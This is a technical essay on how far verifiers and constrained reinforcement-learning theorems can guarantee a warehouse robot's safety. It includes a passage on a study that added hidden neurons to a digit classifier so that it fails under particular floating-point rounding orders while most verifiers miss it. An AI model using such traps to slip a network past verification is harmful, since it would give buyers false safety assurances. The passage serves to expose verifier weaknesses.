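The robot's policy is probably a neural network, and engineers use a different kind of tool, called a neural-network verifier, to prove things about neural networks. A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the range. For example, the property might be that the robot brakes whenever its sensors report a person within 1.4 metres. Engineers also use verifiers on the mathematical certificates that accompany some trained policies.

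Many verifiers pass ranges of values through the network. If one input lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and another between 0 and 0.2, then twice the first minus the second must lie between 1.6 and 2.2. The verifier repeats this kind of calculation through every layer, and if the final range stays within the safe limit, the constraint is proved for those inputs. If the ranges are too wide to show whether the constraint holds, the verifier splits the inputs into smaller regions and tries again.

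Most of these tools have no small kernel, so a user who relies on their verdict has to trust the whole program, including any outside solver it calls. Some verifiers produce a proof for a separate program to check, but *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) points out that this technique is tied to a particular verifier and can't test most others.

Arithmetic causes a further difficulty. The proof usually concerns a network that calculates with real numbers, but a computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds the results. Take this sum:

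> 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 should give 1. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, the computer gets 0 because it can't represent 16,777,217 and rounds the first result down to 16,777,216. The order of the steps matters, because subtracting first gives 1 even in single precision.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) uses rounding errors to find inputs for which two verifiers had given false assurances. Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed a network that causes numerical errors in the solver some verifiers rely on, which makes the resulting proof wrong. A verifier can also calculate correctly and prove a true theorem about the network in exact arithmetic, while the rounded version on the robot behaves differently.

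In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) took a network that reads handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy and added a few neurons that compute sums like the one above. Depending on the result, the network either behaved normally or gave answers designed to be wrong, which cut its accuracy to 0.11%. They then ran eight verifiers in ten set-ups on 100 images to see which would detect the added behaviour.

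| What sets off the bad behaviour | Computing environments that set it off | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A different number format from the verifier's | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With the easy version, one graphics processor gave bad answers when it processed images one at a time and good answers when it processed ten together. The hardest version is a weaker result because none of the environments Szász and colleagues tried triggered it. On the older network by Zombori and colleagues, three of the eight set-ups that produced a result gave a wrong one.

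These networks contain deliberate traps, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one by chance. Rounding changes the output of most networks slightly, and an engineer can allow for this by proving that the robot brakes with a margin to spare. But a buyer can't assume that a network from an untrusted supplier has no trap. Szász and colleagues suggest that verification could be sound on a machine that always adds numbers in the same known order, provided the verifier follows the machine's order and rounding rules.

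Verifiers also have ordinary programming bugs, which are hard to find when nobody knows whether the property being checked is true. To create cases with known answers, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular inputs while keeping those mistakes hard to find with the usual search methods. This gave them 206 cases in which they knew the property was false, so any verifier that reported it as proven had a bug.

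Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, and three of them "proved" properties that were false. α,β-CROWN proved 10 false properties in one mode and 7 in another. NeuralSAT proved 10 and 4 in its two modes, and the 2023 version of Marabou proved 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou proved none, though neither could handle the 20 cases that used transformers, a newer type of network. These counts are a poor guide to how often the verifiers make errors in everyday use, because the test cases were built to be difficult and the errors were concentrated in a few types of network.

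The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a shared library that assumed two settings of an averaging layer were always equal and silently gave wrong bounds when they weren't. The library's developers have fixed this. Anyone who had compared the two verifiers on a network where the settings differed might have taken their agreement as confirmation, even though the same error affected both. Marabou's developers suspected that its error came from its connection to an outside solver, but they did not find the exact cause.

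The main public competition for these tools depends heavily on comparing their answers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that the organizers generally don't know the true answers in advance. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 15 times in 16. But the organizers can penalize a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported that it had verified every case in one set of problems, and no competitor could refute any of them, but the results later turned out to be unsound. The 2025 competition also adopted a soundness benchmark, which makes it less dependent on rival tools to catch mistakes.

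### How much of the doubt belongs to the checker

When someone writes a proof in good faith and checks it with a mature proof assistant, the checker accounts for very little of the doubt. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that the learned cost function misses a dangerous patch and a 0.1% chance that the checker has accepted a false proof. These figures are invented, but the second is probably too high. The chance of at least one of these errors is at most 5.1%, and a perfect checker would reduce it only to 5%. The buyer would do better to spend money on looking for dangerous patches that the cost function misses than on improving the checker.

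An AI-written proof deserves more suspicion, especially if the agent searched for a long time and only one checker has accepted the proof. Even then, rechecking it with current, independent checkers removes much of the extra doubt and requires only some computer time. Rechecking would not reveal that a specification leaves out the forklift corner, because every checker would still accept the proof.

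Neural-network verifiers have produced false results in tests on small networks, they often share code, and many of their theorems are about an idealized network that no computer runs. If the robot's guarantee depends on one, a buyer should count the verifier among the main sources of doubt, and ask which number format the proof assumes and whether the robot uses it.

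## What the theorems say when the constraint is known

Suppose a safety engineer walks through the warehouse and correctly marks every dangerous patch of floor. Nobody then has to infer a cost function from recordings, and the only task left is to train the robot to earn as much reward as it can within the budget. Most theorems about constrained reinforcement learning address this easier problem. Any weakness in them remains when the cost function is learned.

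### A price for unsafe seconds

A widely used training method, called the primal–dual method, replaces the constraint with a price. The price λ (lambda) is the amount of reward that the robot loses for each unit of cost. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, set the method out as a short loop:

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Train a policy to maximize reward minus λ times cost.
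3. Measure the policy's average cost, then raise λ if the cost is over budget or lower it if the cost is under budget.
4. Go back to step 2.

The rule for step 3, with a step size η (eta), is

> new λ = max(0, λ + η(*J*c(π) − *d*))

Any ordinary reinforcement-learning program can carry out step 2, because reward minus λ times cost is just another reward. The designer also doesn't have to guess the right value of λ. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that choosing such weights by hand can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

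Suppose each run lasts 1,000 seconds, with no discounting, and the budget is 25 seconds in forbidden patches. The robot can take a shortcut through a forbidden strip, which earns a reward of 100 per run but uses 50 seconds of forbidden time, or a detour, which earns 80 and uses none. With a penalty of λ per forbidden second, the shortcut is worth 100 − 50λ and the detour is worth 80.

With η = 0.01, the robot begins with the shortcut and λ rises to 0.25. The shortcut is still worth 87.5, so the robot keeps taking it and λ rises to 0.5. Now the shortcut is worth only 75, so the robot switches to the detour. The detour is under budget, so λ falls back to 0.25 and the robot returns to the shortcut. It keeps alternating for as long as training lasts.

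The best policy within the budget takes the shortcut on a random half of its runs, which gives an average reward of 90 and an average cost of 25.

### Why a price can be enough

Paternain and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the method looks for a price at all. For each λ, let *D*(λ) be the highest value that any policy can reach for

> reward − λ(cost − *d*)

A policy within the budget has a cost of at most *d*, so the second term never lowers its value. Its reward therefore can't exceed *D*(λ), whatever λ is. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this upper limit as low as possible. In the example, *D*(λ) is the larger of 100 − 25λ and 80 + 25λ. At λ = 0.4 it reaches its lowest value, 90, which is also the reward of the best policy within the budget. Paternain and colleagues proved that the lowest upper limit always equals the best reward within the budget, which means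 the duality gap is zero.

The match depends on the robot choosing its route at random. If it had to stick to one route, the best it could do within the budget would be 80, leaving a gap of 10.

The proof describes each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Reward and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, and for any two policies there is a third whose frequencies lie halfway between theirs. These two properties make the problem convex, and a standard result about such problems shows that the gap is zero.

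The theorem requires that rewards and costs be bounded and that some policy be strictly under budget (Slater's condition). A robot that stays on its charger has a cost of 0, so any positive budget satisfies Slater's condition. But setting the budget to zero to forbid every unsafe step violates it, because no policy can have a negative cost.

Finding the correct λ isn't enough to solve the constrained problem, although, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, zero duality gap makes constrained learning seem no harder than ordinary learning apart from the search for λ. In the example, the correct λ is 0.4, and at that value the shortcut, the detour and every random mixture of them score 80. A program that trains with this λ may therefore return the shortcut, which uses twice the budget. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement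 Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, accordingly warn against confusing the constrained problem with ordinary training at a fixed λ.

Paternain and colleagues also proved that the primal–dual method converges, but their result is about *D*(λ), not the policy's cost. In the example, *D*(λ) is 93.75 when λ is 0.25 and 92.5 when λ is 0.5. A smaller step size would bring both values closer to 90, but the robot would still switch between costs of 0 and 50.

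### Averages over runs and over policies

The budget limits only the average cost, so a policy can meet a budget of 25 even if 95% of its runs cost 0 and 5% cost 500. Partly for this reason, *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes CMDPs as often inappropriate for highly safety-critical uses.

Limiting the average cost gives some protection against bad runs. Since costs are never negative, at most a fraction *d*/*x* of runs can cost *x* or more. With a budget of 25, no more than 5% of runs can cost 500 or more, so the policy above is as bad as the budget allows at that level. But the rule doesn't limit how many runs include an unsafe second, because 25/1 is more than 100%. To guarantee that 999 runs in 1,000 have no unsafe second, the designer would need a budget of 0.001.

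Kim and colleagues' loop returns a mixture policy, so its guarantee also applies to an average over the policies from training. After 1,000 rounds in the example, the mixture contains 501 shortcut policies and 499 detour policies, with an average cost of 25.05. The excess over the limit shrinks as training continues.

If the vendor draws one policy from the mixture for each warehouse, about half its customers will get a robot that drives through the forbidden strip on every run. If the robot instead draws a new policy before each run, every customer's robot will drive through the strip on about half its runs. The last policy, from round 1,000, always takes the shortcut.

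### Violations that cancel

Some robots have to learn while they work, so what happens during training matters too. Researchers often measure this by regret, the total shortfall over all the training runs. For a safety constraint, the usual version adds up *J*c(π) − *d* for each policy the robot tries. In the example, a shortcut run contributes +25 and a detour run −25. A robot that takes the shortcut 501 times and the detour 499 times therefore has a total of only 50 after 1,000 runs, even though it broke the limit on 501 of them.

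Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that a method could be unsafe in every second run and still have zero regret by this measure. They say that driving very cautiously on the next run doesn't make up for crashing into a wall. They instead use strong regret, which counts each violation and gives no credit for runs under budget. In the example, the strong regret is 501 × 25 = 12,525.

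In 2020, Efroni and colleagues proved good bounds on strong regret for methods based on linear programming. They left open whether similar bounds could be proved for primal–dual methods, which people prefer for large problems because they are faster. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gave a first bound for a related but slow method. Müller and colleagues then proved that, for an efficient primal–dual method, strong regret over *T* runs grows at most roughly as *T* to the power 0.93. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni, 2024) reduced this bound to roughly √*T*.

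The improvement from *T*^0.93 to √*T* is much larger than it looks. If the total violation grows as *T*^0.93, the average violation per run falls as *T*^−0.07. Ignoring constants, bringing that average down to 0.1 takes about 200 trillion runs, compared with 100 runs if the total grows as √*T*.

Newer bounds don't always use the stronger measure. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) adds up the violations over all runs before discarding a negative total, so a cautious run can still offset an unsafe one.

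### Getting the last policy to settle down

The robot in the example alternates because a small change in λ moves it from always taking the shortcut to never taking it. Several recent methods make this switch more gradual with an entropy bonus, which is extra reward for being unpredictable. Many of them also pull λ gently towards zero.

Suppose the robot chooses its route once per run and gets a bonus of 5 times the entropy of that choice. The best policy at price λ then takes the shortcut with probability

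> 1 / (1 + e^((50λ − 20)/5))

This is 50% at λ = 0.4 and changes smoothly on either side. With the same step size as before, the first five rounds go like this:

| Round | λ, no bonus | Average cost, no bonus | λ, with bonus | Average cost, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 49.1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.24 | 41.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.41 | 24.2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.40 | 25.2 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 25.0 |

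The policy converges, so the engineer can install the last one training produces. Researchers call a theorem about this policy a last-iterate guarantee. In most problems the bonus also moves the policy away from the best one. A smaller bonus reduces this error but slows convergence.

Early theorems of this kind guaranteed only very slow convergence. Lu and colleagues compare how many policy updates different methods need to get within ε of the best policy when the program can calculate rewards and costs exactly. The number grows as 1/ε¹⁰ for Müller and colleagues' method and as 1/ε^3.5 for Lu and colleagues' fastest single-loop method. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10 billion updates compared with about 3,200. Two other rates in the comparison depend on constants that may have no upper limit, so an engineer can't use those theorems to work out how long to train.

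Most of the earlier results also assumed that a run could start in any state, including, for the robot, the middle of the forklift corner. Lu and colleagues removed this assumption. Tran and colleagues worked on the harder case in which the robot must explore an unknown environment, and reduced the number of runs needed from about 1/ε¹⁴ to 1/ε⁶. At ε = 0.1, this is a million runs instead of 100 trillion.

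A last-iterate guarantee solves the problem of choosing among stored policies, but it still concerns an average over runs. The settled policy in the table takes the shortcut half the time, so its expected cost is 25, but each run actually costs either 0 or 50. Lu and colleagues note that the best policy in a CMDP generally has to be random, so this gap isn't limited to the example.

### A bound looser than the worst case

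*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a method, CPO, that is meant to keep policies from going far over the budget at any point in training. CPO changes the policy only slightly at each update, because data from the old policy predict the new one's cost fairly well when the two are close. It picks the best nearby policy whose predicted cost is within the budget.

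Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how wrong the prediction can be. For each new policy,

> *J*c(π) ≤ *d* + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest average policy change allowed in one update, not the failure probability of a PAC bound. The term ε_C measures how much future cost can change, in the worst state, if the agent follows the new policy for one step and then returns to the old one.

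With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 1, the allowed excess is

> √0.02 × 0.99 × 1 / 0.01² ≈ 1,400

If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous.

The problem is the squared term in the denominator, (1 − γ)². One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the cost adds up over a long run. The other appears because a small change in behaviour now affects which states the robot reaches later, and those differences can build up too.

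With a budget of 25, the bound would still rule something out if ε_C were below about 0.05, which is possible when an update barely affects safety anywhere. The designer could also shrink the updates, but to reduce the excess to 1 with ε_C = 1, δ would have to be about 0.000000005, two million times smaller. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would stay fully within the budget, but rejected it because its steps would be too small in practice.

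The program people run departs further from the theorem. It replaces the cost with a straight-line approximation and estimates everything from samples. It sometimes takes a bad step that puts it over budget, and then makes a special update to bring the cost down. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the bound to a newer method and acknowledges that both versions of the bound leave out errors in estimating costs from samples.

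CPO still kept costs close to the limit in Achiam and colleagues' own tests, but the evidence for that comes from the tests rather than the theorem.

### How much data a guarantee needs

Other theorems give an amount of data that is enough to learn a good policy. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, assume a simulator that can produce the outcome of any action in any state. They consider two cases, both of which require a reward within ε of the best possible. The policy's cost may exceed the budget by up to ε in the relaxed case, but may not exceed it at all in the strict case.

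With *S* states and *A* actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are

> relaxed: *SA* / ((1 − γ)³ε²)
>
> strict: *SA* / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²)

ζ (zeta) is the slack, which is how far under budget the safest possible policy can stay. If a robot can use none of the budget by staying on its charger, the slack equals the whole budget.

With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 (1% of the largest possible total), the relaxed case needs 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 10 billion samples. The strict case needs 100 trillion divided by ζ², which is (100/ζ)² times as many as the relaxed case. This is 16 times as many with a budget of 25, and 40,000 times as many, or 400 trillion samples, with a budget of 0.5.

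A simulator producing a million samples a second would take under three hours for the relaxed case and nearly 13 years for the strict case with a budget of 0.5. The constants in the proof for the relaxed case multiply the total by at least another 4,600, although constants in such proofs are often larger than necessary.

A tight budget is therefore hard to guarantee, but a designer needs one to make bad runs rare. The relaxed case does not avoid this problem unless ε is also small. With a budget of 0.5 and ε = 1, a policy could have a cost of 1.5, three times the budget, and still count as a success.

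Vaswani and colleagues proved that, for some problems, every method needs about as many samples as their strict bound, so better mathematics can't remove the difficulty in general. A tiny error in estimating the cost can make the best policy appear to break the budget, and avoiding that error takes a lot of data. The problems in their proof are artificial, however, and a real warehouse may be easier.

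The strict goal is usually called "zero violation", a name that could easily mislead a buyer. It means that the average cost is within the budget, with high probability over the samples, and Vaswani and colleagues prove this only for a mixture policy.

Later papers have extended these results. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) covers several budgets at once. Liu, Li and Yang have the agent learn by acting, without a simulator. Their relaxed bound is *SAH*³/ε² runs of *H* steps each. With 100-step runs and the same states, actions and ε as before, that is 10 billion runs, which would take a single robot about 32,000 years at one step per second.

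A thousand states is also very few. A grid of 50 by 20 squares needs that many for the robot's position alone. Adding the position of one person on the same grid raises the number of states to a million and multiplies the number of samples by a thousand.

### What changes with a deep network

Most of the theorems above rely on assumptions that don't fit a deep neural network working from camera images and distance readings.

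| Assumption | Who relies on it | Does it hold for the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| A finite list of states | Vaswani and colleagues; Müller and colleagues | No, since positions and images vary continuously |
| A solver that finds nearly the best policy at each price | Paternain and colleagues; Vaswani and colleagues | Nobody can tell, because the best policy is unknown |
| Policies flexible enough to imitate any other policy | Paternain and colleagues | Usually not |
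| Fixed dynamics | All of them | Only until the layout or the traffic changes |
| Data about every state and action | Vaswani and colleagues | Only in a simulator, which may be inaccurate |
| A policy strictly under budget | Nearly all of the primal–dual results | Yes, if the budget is above zero and the robot can stay parked |

Neural networks used in practice may not meet the requirement for flexible policies. Large networks can approximate almost any function, but Paternain and colleagues point out that the ones people use generally output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Suppose the best policy passes a pillar on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A network that outputs one average direction and a spread around it can't represent this, and its average direction leads straight into the pillar. Even when the approximation is good,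 the bound multiplies the error in the policy by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

Paternain and colleagues tested their method on a small grid with a safe bridge and an unsafe one. The duality gap practically vanished when they solved each training problem exactly. When they instead took a single step of ordinary policy training, the gap shrank more slowly and settled only near zero. Exact solutions are easy to compute on a grid, but training a deep network is closer to the single-step version.

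Tran and colleagues replace the list of states with a list of features, such as distances and speeds, and assume that rewards, costs and movements depend linearly on these features. The amount of data needed then depends on the number of features. Steier recommends testing such an assumption before relying on it. The engineer fits the linear model to data from random driving and checks whether its prediction errors on held-out data grow as the runs get longer. If they do, the features are not good enough and the bound doesn't apply.

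CPO's theorem doesn't require a finite list of states or flexible policies, and it covers neural networks of any design. That generality is valuable, but the theorem gives the bound of 1,400 on a cost that can't exceed 100. The informative theorems are therefore about small, idealized problems, while the one that covers deep networks typically doesn't rule out any possible cost.

### Proofs on paper

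Most of these proofs exist only on paper, where small errors can go unnoticed. In the strict case, Vaswani and colleagues' method tightens the budget by a small margin during training to allow for errors in the data. Their theorem gives this margin as ε(1 − γ)ζ/20, but the proof outline uses ε(1 − γ)ζ/40. The mismatch seems harmless because it affects only the constants, but a proof checker would have rejected it and might also catch an error that mattered.

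Researchers have begun to machine-check the foundations of reinforcement learning. In the CertRL project, Koundinya Vajjha and colleagues used Coq to prove that value iteration and policy iteration, two classic ways of computing an optimal policy, converge. Maximilian Schäffeler and Mohammad Abdulaziz went further by using Isabelle to verify programs that solve problems with finitely many states, which they then ran on standard examples. In 2025, Shangtong Zhang used Lean to prove the convergence of Q-learning, a method that learns from experience without a model of its environment.

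These three projects concern problems without a safety budget. Now that AI agents can write long formal proofs cheaply, someone probably just has to decide to extend this work to the primal–dual method. The most useful extension would follow Schäffeler and Abdulaziz in verifying a program as well as a theorem, because a paper proof about CPO doesn't cover the approximations in the code that trains the robot.

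## What the theorems say when the constraint is learned from demonstrations

If no engineer can mark the dangerous patches, a program has to infer them from the forty hours of recordings. A theorem about the finished robot then has to cover both the inference and the training. Such theorems exist, but they guarantee less than theorems for known constraints.

### Better-paid routes that nobody took

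Inverse constrained reinforcement learning relies on the inference that if an expert could have earned more reward by acting differently but never did, some constraint probably ruled out the alternative. For example, if a driver knows the building and is keen to finish, but always takes a 50-second route when a 40-second one is open, the driver presumably has a reason to avoid the faster route.

The inference can be proved under strong enough assumptions. Zhang and colleagues assume that the expert follows the best safe route and that the program knows exactly how the robot moves. Suppose the robot makes a different sequence of moves from some point on the expert's route, then finishes the job in the best safe way from wherever that sequence ends. If the total reward is higher than the expert's, the sequence must break the constraint somewhere. Otherwise the whole route would be safe and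 earn more than the expert's, which contradicts the assumption that the expert follows the best safe route.

Zhang and colleagues don't expect these assumptions to hold exactly, so they use the theorem as a guide to which behaviour looks suspicious. Real drivers get tired and have habits. If they all overlook a safe shortcut, the program will mark it as dangerous, so the company will make fewer deliveries, but nobody will be harmed. If they regularly cut a dangerous corner, the program will treat cutting it as safe.

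The theorem also does not determine which part of the better route is dangerous. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, generate better routes than the demonstrated ones, treat each as unsafe, and look for a set of dangerous places that fits all the routes. Suppose a shortcut crosses squares 1, 2 and 3, and other recordings show drivers crossing 1 and 3. Then square 2 must be dangerous. If no driver crossed 3, the danger could be in 2, in 3 or in both. Chou and colleagues prove that their method learns a guaranteed subset of the dangerous places, which protects against false alarms. A robot that works near people needs the opposite guarantee, that the learned set includes every dangerous place.

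### A game between two players

Kim and colleagues turned the inference into a game with a theorem about its result. One player is a program that chooses policies, and the other is a program that chooses cost functions from a class fixed in advance. The game goes like this:

1. The constraint player proposes a cost function.
2. The policy player finds the policy with the highest reward whose cost under that function is no higher than the expert's.
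3. The constraint player takes all the policies so far and picks the cost function that charges them most, compared with the expert.
4. The players repeat steps 2 and 3.

In the warehouse, the constraint player penalizes each forbidden shortcut as the robot tries it, until the robot can't outperform the drivers by doing anything they avoided.

Write π_E for the expert's policy, *J*r for expected total reward, *J*c for expected total cost under the true cost function, and *T* for the number of steps in a run. Kim and colleagues' theorem is that at least one of the cost functions proposed during the game leads to a policy π with

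> *J*r(π) ≥ *J*r(π_E)
>
> *J*c(π) ≤ *J*c(π_E) + ε̄*T*

In words, the robot earns at least as much as the expert, and its true cost exceeds the expert's by at most ε̄*T*. Here ε̄ is the constraint player's average regret, which measures how much better it would have done per round by always using the single cost function that was best in hindsight. Standard methods bring this regret towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

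The proof is short. The expert's own policy always meets the limit in step 2, so the best permitted policy earns at least as much reward. For safety, suppose the robot's policies have a much higher cost than the expert's under the true function. The constraint player could then have given them a high excess cost by choosing the true function in every round, so its regret would be large. If the regret is small, the average excess cost must therefore be small, and the policy from at least one round has an excess cost no higher than the average. The published proof swaps two terms near the end, but this is harmless because the previous line has them in the correct order.

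The safety half of the theorem limits the robot relative to the drivers, not the company's budget. If the budget is 25 seconds per run and the drivers spend 30 seconds in forbidden patches, the theorem allows the robot 30 too. The advantage of this comparison is that the drivers only have to be safe enough to copy, not optimal, so the theorem applies to clumsy drivers whom Zhang and colleagues' argument excludes.

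The theorem assumes that the reward is known, as most of these methods do. Without a known reward, many combinations of reward and constraint could explain the same behaviour, as Liu and colleagues point out. The theorem also requires a solver that finds the best permitted policy in step 2, which is hard to confirm for a deep network. Finally, it assumes that the expert's average cost under every candidate function is known exactly, although the company can only estimate it from recordings. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore this error.

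Realizability, the assumption that the class contains the true cost function, matters most for safety. Suppose it fails, and the closest function in the class is wrong by up to ξ at each step. That function may undercount the robot's cost and overcount the expert's, so the permitted excess grows by 2ξ*T* over a run of *T* steps. With 1,000 steps and ξ = 0.01, that is 20 seconds, most of a 25-second budget. For a crescent-shaped danger zone and a class of rectangles, ξ is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

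A neural network can represent a crescent, but a richer class also contains many more functions that fit the recordings. Kim and colleagues recovered the true constraint when they allowed only simple linear functions of a robot's speed or position. Even knowing the right form may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues gave a program one demonstration and the form of the constraint, a line that a simulated robot must not cross, and the program had to find the line's position. The true position was −3 for both robots they tested. The program estimated −2.98 for the first and −2.05 for the second, an error that closed off safe ground. An earlier method estimated −3.99 for the second robot, which treated nearly one unit of forbidden ground as safe.

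The theorem is also hard to use because it doesn't identify which round is the good one. Kim and colleagues keep the cost function that does best on validation data, but nobody can score the candidates on true cost without knowing the true cost function. The guarantee also tightens slowly, because the average regret typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* after *N* rounds. Ignoring constants, bringing the permitted excess down to 1 second in a 1,000-step run takes a million rounds, each with a complete training run inside it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) used five. The method may still work well after five rounds, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

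### What the recordings can't settle

If two cost functions differ only where no driver goes, no amount of computation can tell them apart. Kim and colleagues worked out how much data it would take to identify the true one. A policy's total cost is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, where the weights are the unknown costs. A grid with 100 squares and 4 possible moves has 400 unknown costs, so identifying them takes about 400 independent equations, and each expert policy can supply one. Their lemma therefore requires as many distinct experts as there are state–action pairs. Each expert must be optimal for a different job and limited by the constraint, and none may be a mixture of the others. A warehouse model with 1,000 states and 10 actions would need 10,000 such experts. Kim and colleagues conclude that identifying the constraint everywhere is too strong a goal.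 They may well be right, but a buyer might assume that a "learned constraint" had been identified everywhere.

Otherwise, the recordings are informative only about places where the drivers had a reason to go. Suppose the forty hours contain 480 runs, none of which enters a certain corner, and that the company initially put the chance that the corner was dangerous at 10%. The drivers stay out of the corner if it is dangerous and cross it on some fraction of runs, which depends on their routes, if it is safe.

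| How often drivers would cross the corner if it were safe | Chance of no crossing in 480 runs if it is safe | Chance that it is dangerous, given no crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 200 | 9% | 55% |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 95% | 10% |

The drivers' absence is fairly strong evidence of danger in the top row. In the bottom row, where coverage is poor, it is almost no evidence, because hardly anyone would have gone there anyway.

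A learning program still has to assign some cost to the corner, so it needs a tie-breaking rule. Some methods tend to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Kim and colleagues trained a program on recordings for one of ten destinations in a maze, and it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of them. With recordings for all ten, it roughly recovered the real walls. Other methods choose the fewest constraints that explain the recordings, and can miss real dangers.

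### The smallest explanation

Yue and colleagues avoid picking a single answer. Their program estimates the feasible cost set, the set of all cost functions that explain the expert's behaviour with as few constraints as possible. For a budget of zero, which forbids every unsafe step, each action falls into one of three groups:

- Actions that the expert takes have no cost.
- Actions that would pay better than the expert's, but that the expert never takes, have a positive cost.
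- Actions that the expert never takes and that would pay no better are "non-critical" and have no cost.

Here "pay better" means that taking the action once and then following the expert would yield more reward than following the expert from the start. The last group is a problem because an action can be dangerous even if it doesn't yield more reward.

In the grid below, the robot moves one square at a time from S to G and earns more the sooner it arrives. The dots mark the route drivers took in the recorded demonstrations. X and Y are both dangerous.

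| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | | • | • | • | |
| **b** | S | • | X | • | G |
| **c** | | | | | |
| **d** | P | | Y | | Q |

The drivers took six moves to get from S to G. Going straight through X would have taken four, so the program infers a penalty for driving into X. Going through Y would have taken eight, and Y isn't on a faster route to G from any other square, so the program gives Y no penalty. These penalties explain the recordings perfectly, and a robot that repeats the recorded job will be safe.

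Then the company adds a job from P to Q. The straight route takes four moves and goes through Y, while a detour takes six. The learned cost function adds no penalty to the straight route, so the robot drives through Y on every run.

The same thing happened to a lesser extent in Yue and colleagues' tests. In two of their four grids, the inferred constraints never fully matched the true ones, because some forbidden squares had no effect on what the expert did. Missing those squares is reasonable if the aim is to explain the expert's behavior. Yue and colleagues list transfer to new settings as future work.

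This limits what their main theorem can assure. The theorem is a PAC bound guaranteeing that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every cost function in the true feasible set has a close counterpart in the estimated set, and the reverse. But in the grid, the function that penalizes both X and Y isn't in the feasible set, because it uses more constraints than are needed to explain the recordings. If that function is the true cost, even an exact estimate of the feasible set would exclude it.

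The theorem also needs a lot of data, because errors grow as they pass through the inference. The program estimates how the robot moves and what the expert does, uses both to work out how much reward the actions the expert didn't take would have earned, and infers costs from that. Suppose γ = 0.99, no step earns a reward of more than 1, and the program's model gets the robot's next position wrong one time in a thousand. By Yue and colleagues' lemma, the estimated gain from an action can then be off by almost 20, when a whole run can earn at most 100. Any error in the inferred cost can then grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), here 100, over a whole run.

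Let *g* be the smallest amount by which any forbidden action would have beaten the expert's. With *S* states, *A* actions, rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, and some constants and logarithms left out, the number of samples that Yue and colleagues prove sufficient for a simple version of their method comes to about

> 16*SA* / (*g*²(1 − γ)⁶ε²)

For the grid with 100 squares and 4 moves, with γ = 0.99, *g* = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is about 6 quadrillion samples. A simulator producing a million samples a second would need 200 years. Vaswani and colleagues' relaxed bound for a known constraint gives 400 million samples for a grid of the same size, which the same simulator would produce in under seven minutes. Both bounds are upper limits, and Yue and colleagues' own experiments clearly used far fewer samples, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. The dependence on *g* is more credible,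 because if a forbidden shortcut saves the drivers very little, their avoiding it is hard to distinguish from chance.

### Permitting only mixtures of what the experts did

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead treats everything as unsafe unless the demonstrations show otherwise. It describes each policy by its average values on a few features. For the robot, these features might be the seconds per run it spends near people and the seconds it spends moving faster than walking pace.

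Suppose two drivers are safe. One averages 30 seconds near people and 0 seconds above walking pace, and the other averages 10 and 40. A robot that averages 20 and 20 must also be safe. Each constraint limits a weighted sum of these times, and the robot's sum is halfway between the drivers' sums, so it is within the limit if theirs are. The same is true of any other point between the two drivers' averages, and it holds for every constraint of this form at once. The program therefore doesn't need the drivers' goals, the number of constraints they obeyed or the limits as inputs.

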